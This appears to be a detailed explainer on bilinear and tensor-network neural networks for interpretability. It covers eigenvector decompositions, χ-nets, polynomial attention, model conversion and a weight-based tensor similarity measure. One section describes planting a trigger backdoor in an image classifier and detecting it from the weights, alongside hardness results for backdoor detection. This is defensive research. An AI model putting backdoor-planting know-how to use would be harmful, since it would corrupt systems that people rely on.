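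XOR needs only one eigenvector. For inputs of 0 and 1, it equals (x0 − x1)², whose matrix has eigenvalue 2 for the direction (1, −1) and 0 for the direction (1, 1). Eigenvectors can be awkward to interpret because squaring removes the sign. Here, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have opposite signs along (1, −1), but the same feature represents both.

### Why ReLU is harder to trace

Sharkey also explains why features are harder to trace through an ordinary layer. We can describe either kind of layer as a linear map followed by a modifier, which multiplies each neuron's sum by some number. In a ReLU layer, the modifier is 1 for neurons with a positive sum and 0 for the others. We have to compute the sums to find out which are positive, so the description doesn't simplify anything. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a geometric description,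 in which a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear map (plus a constant) in each.

In a bilinear layer, the modifier Lx is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, the output is a sum over pairs of features, and we can calculate each pair's contribution from the weights alone. In a ReLU layer, a third feature could switch a neuron off and erase a pair's contribution through that neuron.

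Sharkey hopes this will help with models that represent far more features than anyone could list. We might understand them by learning how a layer builds features from a smaller set, as we can understand a program without listing everything it could output. Sharkey calls this part of the argument speculative.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvector method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors from the weights and displayed them as images.

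The leading eigenvectors for digits looked like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two matched the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tended to match strokes that would turn the 5 into something else. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero.

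In an earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. But they also found that a single eigenvector can be misleading. The three images that most strongly activated the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that matches horizontal lines across the middle probably cancels out this activation.

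Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a problem with a known answer, an earlier interpretability challenge that asked people to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular 1 or the negative of that image. They trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector resembled the hidden image. The network squares the dot product of the input and the eigenvector, so the negative image counts too. Finding the rule this way required neither the data nor a hint. However, the method doesn't work on the original classifier, so they solved the puzzle only for their own network.

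The eigenvectors also showed overfitting, where a network relies on chance patterns in its training data. In networks trained without noise, some eigenvectors had large entries at isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed most of these large entries and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

Pearce and colleagues then used eigenvectors to make the networks misclassify images. They calculated a faint pattern from an eigenvector for the digit 3, without running the network or training anything. Adding this pattern to the test images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and made the network label more images as 3. For a network trained without noise, changing only outer-edge pixels that are used in fewer than 1% of images was enough to cause misclassification. These results are stronger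 evidence than the eigenvectors' resemblance to digits, because they show that the eigenvectors affect the network's output.

### Small language models

For a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP layer, Sharkey expanded the whole calculation into separate paths. A token can contribute to the MLP layer's input directly or through attention, and the layer multiplies these contributions in pairs. If we take the attention weights as given, each path has a fixed tensor.

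*Weight-based Decomposition* applied this idea to a 22-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. It searched the weights, without running the model on any stories, for pairs of tokens that make the model predict a quotation mark. For one part of the attention layer, 99 of the 100 largest weights linked a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

In deeper models, an MLP layer's outputs no longer correspond directly to words, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful output directions. They studied a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on children's stories, and found a circuit that handles phrases such as "not bad". One output feature raises the probability of positive words after a negation. Its largest interactions are between features for negation and negative sentiment, neither of which has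 much effect alone.

This circuit resembles the product x0 · x1, with x0 for negation and x1 for negative sentiment. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel, just as ¼x1² − ¼x1² = 0 when x0 is 0. A negation next to it strengthens the positive term.

Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation from only these two eigenvectors with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The circuit is therefore a simplified account of the feature, even though the full matrix is exact. They also say they cherry-picked this circuit.

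A broader test covered many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

However, these numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. In the 335-million-parameter model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The tensor shows exactly how a layer combines its inputs, but the features used to interpret the result come from the autoencoder, a second model trained on sample data.

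### Stacking layers

Each additional bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial. If one layer computes XOR as (x0 − x1)², two layers can compute the parity of four bits:

((x0 − x1)² − (x2 − x3)²)²

This has degree 4, and L layers can reach degree 2^L. For a 28 × 28 image, a polynomial of degree 8 has about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ coefficients per output, so we can't write out the tensor of even a three-layer network. But we can store the network as a tree of small cores. All copies of a layer in this tree are identical, so three layers with 256 neurons each need only about 400,000 numbers.

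The simplest way to analyse a deep network is to work backwards. Each eigenvector of the last layer serves as an output direction for the layer before it, each of those directions has its own eigenvectors, and so on. But with 300 neurons per layer, this gives 90,000 eigenvectors per output for two layers and 27 million for three. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg don't expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

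*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* instead looks for the important directions at each connection between layers of a χ-net:

1. Starting from the input, rewrite each core so that its output directions are independent and equally scaled, and move whatever is left over into the next core.
2. Starting from the output, calculate how much each direction at a connection contributes to the tensor of the whole network.
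3. Drop the directions that contribute little.

The first two steps use only gauge freedom, so they don't change the function. The last step makes the network an approximation. There is a bound on the error in the tensor, but none yet on how many more mistakes the network makes as a result. The computation grows linearly with the number of layers and with the fourth power of their width, so a width of 256 requires about 4.3 billion operations per layer.

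The main example is a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. Dropping about 70% of the directions did not reduce its accuracy, and dropping 90% reduced it only slightly. Analysing each layer separately would not have shown this, because no single core has such a simple structure.

The first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of the weight in their matrices was on products with the constant 1, which only scale the other input. The features of the last layer could therefore be traced back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. This makes the network easy to interpret, but the example barely tests the method on products of products. The paper warns that deeper models may have complex interactions across several layers, which would be harder to interpret.

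The paper's abstract describes the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ordinary networks, but its own comparison on SVHN shows a small gap:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Polynomials also cause a practical problem, because their values grow quickly. Doubling the input of a three-layer network multiplies its terms of degree 8 by 256. Deep networks usually prevent this growth with normalisation, which divides each list of numbers by its size, but this division isn't a polynomial. The χ-nets instead divide by a single average, which is fixed after training and can be absorbed into the weights.

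### Attention without softmax

A transformer also needs a polynomial form of attention. Ordinary attention gives each token a score for every token it can draw on, then uses softmax to turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, and neither operation is polynomial.

Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Each score is a product of two tokens' vectors, so it has degree 2, and the product of two scores has degree 4. The layer then multiplies that product by the information it passes on, which adds one more degree, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the layer as a polynomial of degree 5. An attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP layer can reach degree 10, and twelve such pairs can reach degree 10¹². People can work with a polynomial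 like this only through its cores, which is how Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks.

### The cost in performance

Many open language models use SwiGLU MLP layers. A SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer with a smooth activation function, Swish, applied to one of the two factors. Sharkey cites 2020 experiments by Shazeer on models with about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers.

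Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. After the same amount of training data, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model matched the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. After the same training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU, because bilinear layers run faster.

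These models still used softmax attention. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaced both the MLP layers and the attention. He trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and compared how long they took to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. Bilinear attention slowed training slightly, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data.

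Riggs's own estimate is much wider, from 15% worse than softmax attention to 10% better. There are several reasons for this:

- Bilinear attention has two sets of scores, so the models that used it had about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran much faster because highly optimised code exists for it. Riggs assumed equal time per step, which may not be right.
- He took the training settings from a project that had tuned them for softmax attention. In earlier runs with smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse, and he suspects that these settings were the reason.
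- His attention layers still normalise some of their inputs in a way that isn't a polynomial, so a small part of the model is not a tensor network.

For long texts, bilinear attention could be faster. Because it has no softmax, we can reorder its multiplications so that the work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. This saves time once the number of tokens exceeds the square of the size of an attention head (the part of the layer that computes one pattern of weights). For a head size of 128, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. (The post says 1,600, but 128² is 16,384.)

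The reordering works because a bilinear attention pattern has rank at most 128², while a softmax pattern can have any rank. So the speed advantage begins at the sequence length where bilinear attention becomes less expressive than softmax attention.

Riggs has not tested how the gap changes with model size, and 500 million parameters is small for a language model today. He doubts that developers would use tensor networks for their most capable models if doing so required, say, 50% more data or computation. In that case, he suggests using smaller tensor networks for specific tasks where reliability matters most.

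### Converting existing models

None of this applies directly to the models people already use. Tarasov and colleagues note that gated layers such as SwiGLU are still the default, and that a layer with a nonlinear activation function has no tensor of this kind. They conclude that anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

Pearce and colleagues found a method that takes less compute. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer multiplies a number z by sigmoid(βz), ordinarily with β = 1. At β = 0, sigmoid(βz) is always ½, so Swish is linear and the layer is bilinear. We can therefore convert a trained model by lowering β to 0 and training it further to recover the lost performance.

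They tried this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β over 120 million tokens and continued training for another 280 million, using a single graphics processor. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same further training at β = 1, so the converted model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

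The whole conversion used about 0.013% as much data as the original training. But it left the softmax attention in place, so only the MLP layers became exact tensors. The converted model also computes a different function from the original, so it is only a stand-in.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the network alone and calculate the quadratic polynomial that fits it best. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of several, which lets them replace training with formulas. For a single ReLU whose input z has mean 0 and variance 1, the best fit is approximately

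ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

The polynomial explains about 97% of the variance in the output, but it fits poorly far from the mean. At z = −5, ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 2.7.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance. In this case the exact formulas took too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg used a simpler assumption about the inputs and then improved the fit by training.

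They also fitted a linear function to the network and removed its most important directions from the test images. Removing four brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still recognise the digits. The linear fit had therefore found directions that the network relies on, but a good average fit is only weak evidence that the function matches the network on rare inputs.

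*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged. It replaces the sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations using single directions, with an autoencoder whose features are polynomials. We can analyse the shapes of these features from the autoencoder's weights, but those weights describe the autoencoder, not the language model.

*TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire standard transformer, including its attention, normalisation and MLP layers, as a linear map given by one large tensor. This tensor is different for each input. For a ReLU, this would mean running the network once, noting whether each neuron is on or off, and treating these settings as fixed. The tensor can therefore help explain what the model did with one text, but it doesn't describe the model on every input.

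### Putting ReLU inside the cores

An ordinary ReLU network has an exact tensor form on real inputs if the cores may contain a nonlinear function. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (Eigel, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) uses tensor trains whose matrices depend on the inputs through a few chosen basis functions. A compositional tensor train applies several such trains in succession, each adding its output to its input.

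With 1, z and |z| as basis functions, ReLU is ½z + ½|z|. The neuron with weights 2 and −1 from the introduction first computes the sum s = 2a − b, and then ½s + ½|s|. For inputs 3 and 4, s is 2 and the output is 1 + 1 = 2. For inputs 1 and 4, s is −2 and the output is −1 + 1 = 0.

Eigel and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any ReLU network. If the network has L layers with p neurons each, the compositional tensor train needs 2L layers, with bond dimensions of at most p. The construction doesn't require retraining the network, rounding its numbers or restricting its inputs.

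The format also solves the problem of ordering the inputs, because one linear layer can rearrange them for the next layer. To test whether two ten-bit strings are equal, a layer with a bond dimension of at most 20 can put corresponding bits next to each other, which avoids the bond dimension of 1,024 that the block order requires.

But a compositional tensor train is not a single tensor network. Contraction can't merge two of its layers if the second takes the absolute value of a sum from the first. Two bilinear layers in a row give a polynomial, whose coefficients form one tensor. With |z| in between, there is no such tensor, so we can't trace an output direction back through the layers as in a χ-net. Eigel and colleagues developed the format to approximate and compress functions, and don't claim that it helps anyone understand a network.

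## Can the tensor form show whether two networks compute the same function?

An explanation of a network usually describes a simpler version of it. To check the explanation, we need to know whether the simpler version computes the same function as the original. Researchers usually run both on sample inputs and compare the outputs, but this can miss rare differences.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much such tests miss in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They looked for circuits, the parts of a network that drive its behaviour on a task, by removing parts of an image classifier one at a time, as long as the rest still gave nearly the same outputs. One version of the search checked this on sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier to prove it for every input in a small region. Depending on the data set, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the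 permitted error throughout the region, compared with 100% of the verified ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but for handwritten digits they took about 612 seconds to find instead of 0.3.

There is probably no fast general method for checking whether two ordinary networks compute the same function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete. A single input on which they differ disproves equivalence, but nobody knows an efficient way to prove equivalence in every case. Two networks are equivalent if their difference is zero everywhere, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence that the time needed to check this grows rapidly with the input dimension.

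Detecting backdoors is harder still, because it means deciding whether some trigger works on all inputs. Wurm proves that for triggers built from finitely many values, this problem is one level above robustness checking in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no reasonable number of robustness checks can replace a search for the trigger.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid these obstacles by changing the architecture. Their measure, tensor similarity, compares two polynomial networks using only the weights.

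### Different weights, same function

A bilinear layer computes D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where each hidden neuron has one row in L and one in R. At least three changes to the weights leave this function as it was:

- putting the hidden neurons in a different order
- doubling a neuron's row in L and halving its row in R
- swapping a neuron's rows in L and R

Any of these changes can make two identical functions look different if we compare their weight matrices entry by entry. Multiplying the matrices out into the layer's three-index tensor removes the differences caused by reordering and rescaling, but not those caused by swapping L and R.

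The smallest example is the layer for x0 · x1 from the previous section, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1). Its tensor is the matrix A with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). If we swap L and R, the layer computes x1 · x0, and its matrix B has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). To compare the two, we take their inner product ⟨A, B⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two arrays gives their cosine similarity:

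sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

The inner product is 0·0 + 1·0 + 0·1 + 0·0 = 0, so the similarity is 0 even though the functions are identical.

Symmetrisation fixes this by replacing each entry with the average over all orders of its input indices, as we did before computing eigenvectors. Both matrices then have the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The inner product is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and each length is √½, so the similarity is ½ / ½ = 1.

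For polynomials of any degree, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity after full symmetrisation is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The proof combines two known facts. First, every polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor, because symmetrisation spreads each coefficient evenly over the entries that contribute to it. Second, two arrays have a cosine similarity of 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

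So two functions with a score of 1 can still differ by a positive scale factor. If we double all the outputs of an image classifier, it still chooses the same labels, but its softmax probabilities become more extreme. To test for equality, we also have to check that the two tensors have the same length.

### An average over Gaussian inputs

Behavioural similarity compares two networks' outputs on a set of inputs. Tensor similarity has a version that does this for infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose every input is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If A and B are the symmetric matrices of two bilinear layers with one output each and no constant terms, the average product of their outputs is

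2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) · tr(B)

The trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For higher degrees, the formula has more terms like this, and each first sums over pairs of equal indices within each tensor. The similarity under what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the Gaussian metric is the formula's value for A and B, divided by the square root of the product of its values for A with itself and B with itself.

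The functions x0² and x1² depend on different inputs, but they count as somewhat similar because neither is ever negative. Their matrices have no nonzero entries in the same position, so ⟨A, B⟩ is 0, but both traces are 1, so the average product is 1. Each function's average product with itself is 2 + 1 = 3, so the similarity is 1/3.

"Data-free" therefore means that no data set is necessary, but the Gaussian metric still assumes a distribution. For images, this distribution is random static.

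### Comparing deep networks layer by layer

The tensor of a deep network is too large to write out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the inner product from the layers. They build on a calculation from *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, which contracts a χ-net with itself to find its important directions. Here, the second copy is a different network. A matrix G records how similar each output of a layer in one network is to each output of the same layer in the other:

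1. Start with the identity matrix for G, because each input is identical to itself and unrelated to the others.
2. Take a hidden neuron from each network, with rows l and r in the first and l′ and r′ in the second. Compute (l·G·l′)(r·G·r′) + (l·G·r′)(r·G·l′). The second term accounts for swapping L and R.
3. Do this for every pair of neurons, and combine the results using the two D matrices. This gives the G for the next layer.
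4. After the last layer, add up the diagonal of G.

For x0 · x1 and x1 · x0, step 2 gives 0·0 + 1·1 = 1. Comparing either function with itself also gives 1, so the similarity is 1, as before.

With 256 neurons per layer, one such comparison takes about 130 million multiplications per layer, and a score needs three comparisons. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second.

But the method only symmetrises each layer separately. Three bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree 8, whose input indices have 40,320 possible orders. Swapping L and R in the cores of the tree produces only 128 of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that full symmetrisation would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation fast.

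This weakens the guarantee for deep networks. Suppose one two-layer network computes (x0 · x1)(x2 · x3) and another computes (x0 · x2)(x1 · x3). Both compute the product of all four inputs. But their first layers have no products in common, so every entry of G is 0, and so is the final score. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute proportional functions, but networks with a lower score may do so too.

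The steps above also leave out the trace terms of the Gaussian metric, so they give x0² and x1² a similarity of 0 instead of 1/3. The paper presents its score as the Gaussian one, but its printed algorithm for bilinear layers computes only the symmetrised inner product.

A complete list of the weight changes that preserve a deep network's function would help to tell whether two networks compute the same function. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) study a related type of network, which applies a polynomial to each neuron's sum. They have such a list for shallow networks, but the general answer for deep ones depends on a conjecture they have proved only in some cases.

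If we only want to know whether two polynomial networks are equal, a simpler test is to run both on one random Gaussian input and compare the outputs. Two different polynomials have probability zero of agreeing on such an input, although rounding may hide a very small difference.

For the same reason, adding a backdoor to a polynomial network must change its outputs on almost all inputs, if only slightly, and not just on images with the trigger. A ReLU neuron, by contrast, can output exactly 0 until the trigger appears. Tensor similarity is more useful for measuring how large a difference is and identifying which outputs it affects.

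### Forgetting a digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure in four experiments, three of them on networks with a single bilinear layer. They saved copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and compared every pair.

In one experiment, a network learned to recognise house numbers from about 73,000 greyscale SVHN images. It began with the digits 0 to 4, and each later stage added one more digit. After it had learned all ten, the next stage repeated the same data, as a control. The following stage left out the 9s, and the last one put them back. The network forgot the 9s while they were missing, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

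Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. We can also compare a single slice, the part of the tensor that belongs to one output. In the slice for the digit 9, the network that had forgotten the 9s resembled the networks that had never been trained on any, and had a similarity near 0 to those trained with 9s. The control stage resembled the other stages that included 9s, so restarting training did not cause the split. The cosine similarity of the raw weights and CKA, a standard comparison of outputs, showed the pattern much less clearly.

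Another test used a second network, trained separately from a different random starting point. Subtracting its tensor before it learned the digit 9 from its tensor afterwards isolates what it learned. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned. Because the similarity is between separately trained networks, this is better evidence that the measure can ignore irrelevant differences in the weights.

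### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In the second experiment, a network with 64 hidden neurons learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Earlier work had found that networks solve this task by placing the numbers on circles, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Each circle has a frequency, the number of times the numbers go round it. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, memorisation and the final solution. The similarities also showed that the network kept changing after it had reached perfect accuracy on new pairs. The frequencies confirm this, since they settled only near the end of training. We know what changed in this case because researchers had already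 worked out the algorithm.

### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

In the third experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier. They put a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

They measured how sharply each method separates the checkpoints from before and after the attack. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them:

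| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if we know the trigger. If we don't, comparing the tensors gives the clearest signal, especially in the slice for the attacked digit. An investigator wouldn't know which digit was attacked, but could check all ten slices.

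The investigator would also need a trusted checkpoint from before the attack. Even then, the score shows only that the function has changed. Harmless training can also change the function, as adding a new digit did in the forgetting experiment. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate the detection of changes more thoroughly than the identification of the components responsible.

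### A small language model

The fourth experiment used a language model with two bilinear attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. The model trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. The comparison covered 101 checkpoints.

Tensor similarity divided training into several distinct periods. According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Those measures were the cosine similarity of the raw weights, the similarity of activations and outputs on text from The Pile, and the similarity of outputs on random Gaussian inputs. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also changed through most of training, which suggests that at least some of the periods are real.

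But nobody has worked out what changed between them. Because the model has two layers, a low score could also mean that the steps of a calculation changed but its result didn't, as in the example with four inputs. The experiment shows that the method runs on a small transformer, but it provides weaker evidence than the other three experiments that the score tracks something meaningful.

### Reading a score below 1

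Two functions with a high similarity score can still give very different outputs on some inputs. For example, f = x0 · x1 and g = x0 · x1 + 0.1 · x2 · x3 have a similarity of 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. But if x0 and x1 are 1 while x2 and x3 are 10, f is 1 and g is 11. Such an input is extremely rare under the Gaussian distribution, so it hardly affects the score, but an attacker could choose it.

The opposite can also happen, because the score counts weights that don't matter on real data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions but 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10. That number is almost never the second-largest, so many weights had little effect on the outputs. Image pixels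 that are nearly always black could cause the same problem.

This test was easier than it sounds, because the high correlations come largely from networks that could not do their task. The networks had no constant input, so they gave the same output for x and −x. Their accuracy was therefore about 50% or less on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero.

We could make the score more relevant to real inputs by starting the calculation with a matrix of how strongly the inputs vary together in the data, instead of the identity matrix. But the score would then depend on a data set again, and could fail to detect a backdoor whose trigger is rare in that data.

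The reason for wanting such a measure was to compare a model with an explanation of it, but none of the four main experiments does this. The comparison is easy for a single output of a bilinear layer. Suppose the output's matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0.5, and our explanation keeps only the eigenvectors for 2 and 1. The symmetrised similarity is the square root of the share of the squared eigenvalues that we keep, which is √(5/5.25), or about 0.98. Whether 0.98 is good enough depends on what the third eigenvector does.

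We also have to write the explanation as a polynomial before we can compare it with the network. An explanation in words has no tensor, and neither does a ReLU network.

### Comparing discrete networks exactly

For networks with finitely many states, basis encodings allow a comparison without symmetrisation or assumptions about the inputs. Each encoding has exactly one 1 per input, in the row of the network's output. If we multiply two encodings entry by entry and add everything up, each input contributes 1 if the networks agree on it and 0 if they don't:

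agreements = Σ over x and y of β₁(y, x) · β₂(y, x)

XOR and OR agree on three of their four inputs, so the sum is 3. The squared length of each encoding is 4, the number of inputs, so the cosine similarity between the encodings is 3/4. For any two discrete functions, this similarity is the share of inputs on which they agree. A similarity of 1 means the functions are equal, and 0.999 means they differ on one input in a thousand. XOR built from three neurons and XOR built from logic gates have a similarity of 1, even though their wiring differs.

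Two networks compute the same function if, in the terms of Goessmann and colleagues, the description of both networks entails that their outputs are equal. Checking this takes a full contraction, which is hard in general and harder for two networks because they share their inputs. Suppose each network has ten first-layer neurons that count over the same 100 binary inputs. The contraction then has to track 20 running totals together, and the full table of these totals has about 10⁴⁰ entries, more than the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs. The problem is smaller if one network is a circuit cut from the other to explain it, because neurons that appear in both need only one running total.

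A SAT solver can answer the yes-or-no question without counting. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) give two binarized networks the same input variables and add the condition that their outputs differ. If the resulting formula has no solution, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, the solution is an input on which they disagree, which a person can examine. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using this to check whether compressing a network has changed its function, or whether the order of two image preprocessing steps matters, but their experiments test only robustness, on classifiers of handwritten digits.

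## Does an exact decomposition make a network understandable?

A SAT solver can prove that a circuit always gives the same output as the network it came from, but a person may be unable to follow either one. The proof shows that the circuit describes the network exactly. To understand the network, a person should also be able to use that description to predict what the network will do, explain why, or change it on purpose.

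People who expect exact tensor networks to help make neural networks understandable can point out that the description is faithful by construction, covers all inputs, and allows algebraic operations such as counting violations or comparing two networks.

Goessmann and colleagues describe the goal as intrinsic explainability, meaning that the architecture itself is explainable. Many explanation methods instead study how a finished model's inputs influence its outputs.

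Exact tensor networks do have all three properties, at least on paper. The dispute is about whether these properties lead to understanding.

### Every program has an exact form

Any program with finitely many states has a basis encoding, including programs that nobody understands. An exact form therefore can't be sufficient for understanding.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes the same gap in ordinary neural networks. We know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron does simple arithmetic, but we don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour we see. A network's weight file is already a faithful description of it for all inputs. Rewriting the network as tensors makes more algebra possible, but it doesn't add information about what the parts mean.

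An exact encoding also copies any redundant steps in the original. Suppose we insert a thousand NOT gates into one wire of an XOR circuit. They cancel in pairs, so the circuit still computes XOR, but its encoding has a thousand extra cores. We can remove these cores by multiplying them together, because the product of two NOT matrices is the identity matrix. We can't expect the redundant steps in a trained network to cancel this easily.

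At the other extreme, we could leave the tensor undivided, as one huge core. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn of the same trick in their own field, where we could call the whole model a single component if exactness were the only requirement. Exactness doesn't favour any of the decompositions between these extremes, so we need another reason to choose one.

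### Different cores, same tensor

Gauge freedom makes this choice harder for tensor trains. Take the neuron that outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are on. In the exact chain from its decision diagram, the first core is (1 − x0, x0), the one-hot vector of the number of inputs on so far. Between this core and the next, we can insert the matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), followed by its inverse, which has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The cores then change as follows:

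| Core | Original | After the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| First, x0 = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| First, x0 = 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Second, x1 = 0 | (1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0; −1, 1, 0) |

For x0 = 1 and x1 = 0, both versions give (0, 1, 0), so the function is the same. But the index between the cores used to hold a count a person could read, and now it holds a mixture. Valverde and colleagues point out that every tensor train has infinitely many equivalent versions, which makes its internal structure harder to interpret or reverse-engineer.

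One response is to agree on a standard version, such as the compressed chain with a single 1 in every row. For general chains, Valverde and colleagues describe canonical forms, in which all cores but one preserve lengths and angles. Repeated singular value decompositions produce these forms for chains and trees, but tensor networks with loops have no exact equivalent in general.

We can also limit ourselves to quantities that don't depend on the version, such as the singular values at a cut through the chain. If the squares of the chain's entries are probabilities, these values give the entanglement entropy, a measure of how strongly the two sides depend on each other. The entropy is 1 bit for two binary features that are always equal, with both values equally likely, and 0 for two independent features. Valverde and colleagues count direct access to such quantities among the main advantages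 of tensor networks. However, the entropy measures only the strength of the dependence, so we still have to find out what connects the two sides.

The CP format has no such freedom if its matrices meet a condition that Joseph Kruskal proved sufficient in 1977. The condition uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. A sum of n products of three vectors is unique, apart from the order of the products and the scaling of the vectors, if the k-ranks of the three matrices whose columns are these vectors add up to at least 2n + 2.

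A bilinear layer shows why the third matrix matters. If the layer has a single output, y = x0² + x1², we can also write this as

y = ½(x0 + x1)² + ½(x0 − x1)²

Both versions are exact, so we can't tell whether the layer's features are the two inputs or their sum and difference. But if the layer has x0² and x1² as separate outputs, all three matrices have a k-rank of 2. The k-ranks add up to 6, which is the required 2 · 2 + 2, so only the version with the two inputs remains.

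Kruskal's condition usually fails in language models. If a layer takes and returns lists of 512 numbers and has 2,048 hidden neurons, no k-rank can exceed 512, so the three k-ranks add up to at most 1,536. The condition requires 4,098. The decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If it is, two researchers would find the same parts, but they still might not be able to say what the parts mean.

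### Bond indices as a place to look

Replacing a weight matrix with a small tensor network creates bond indices, which don't exist in an ordinary neural network. In a position paper, Hamreras and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers should study these new internal spaces because they could show how features develop from layer to layer.

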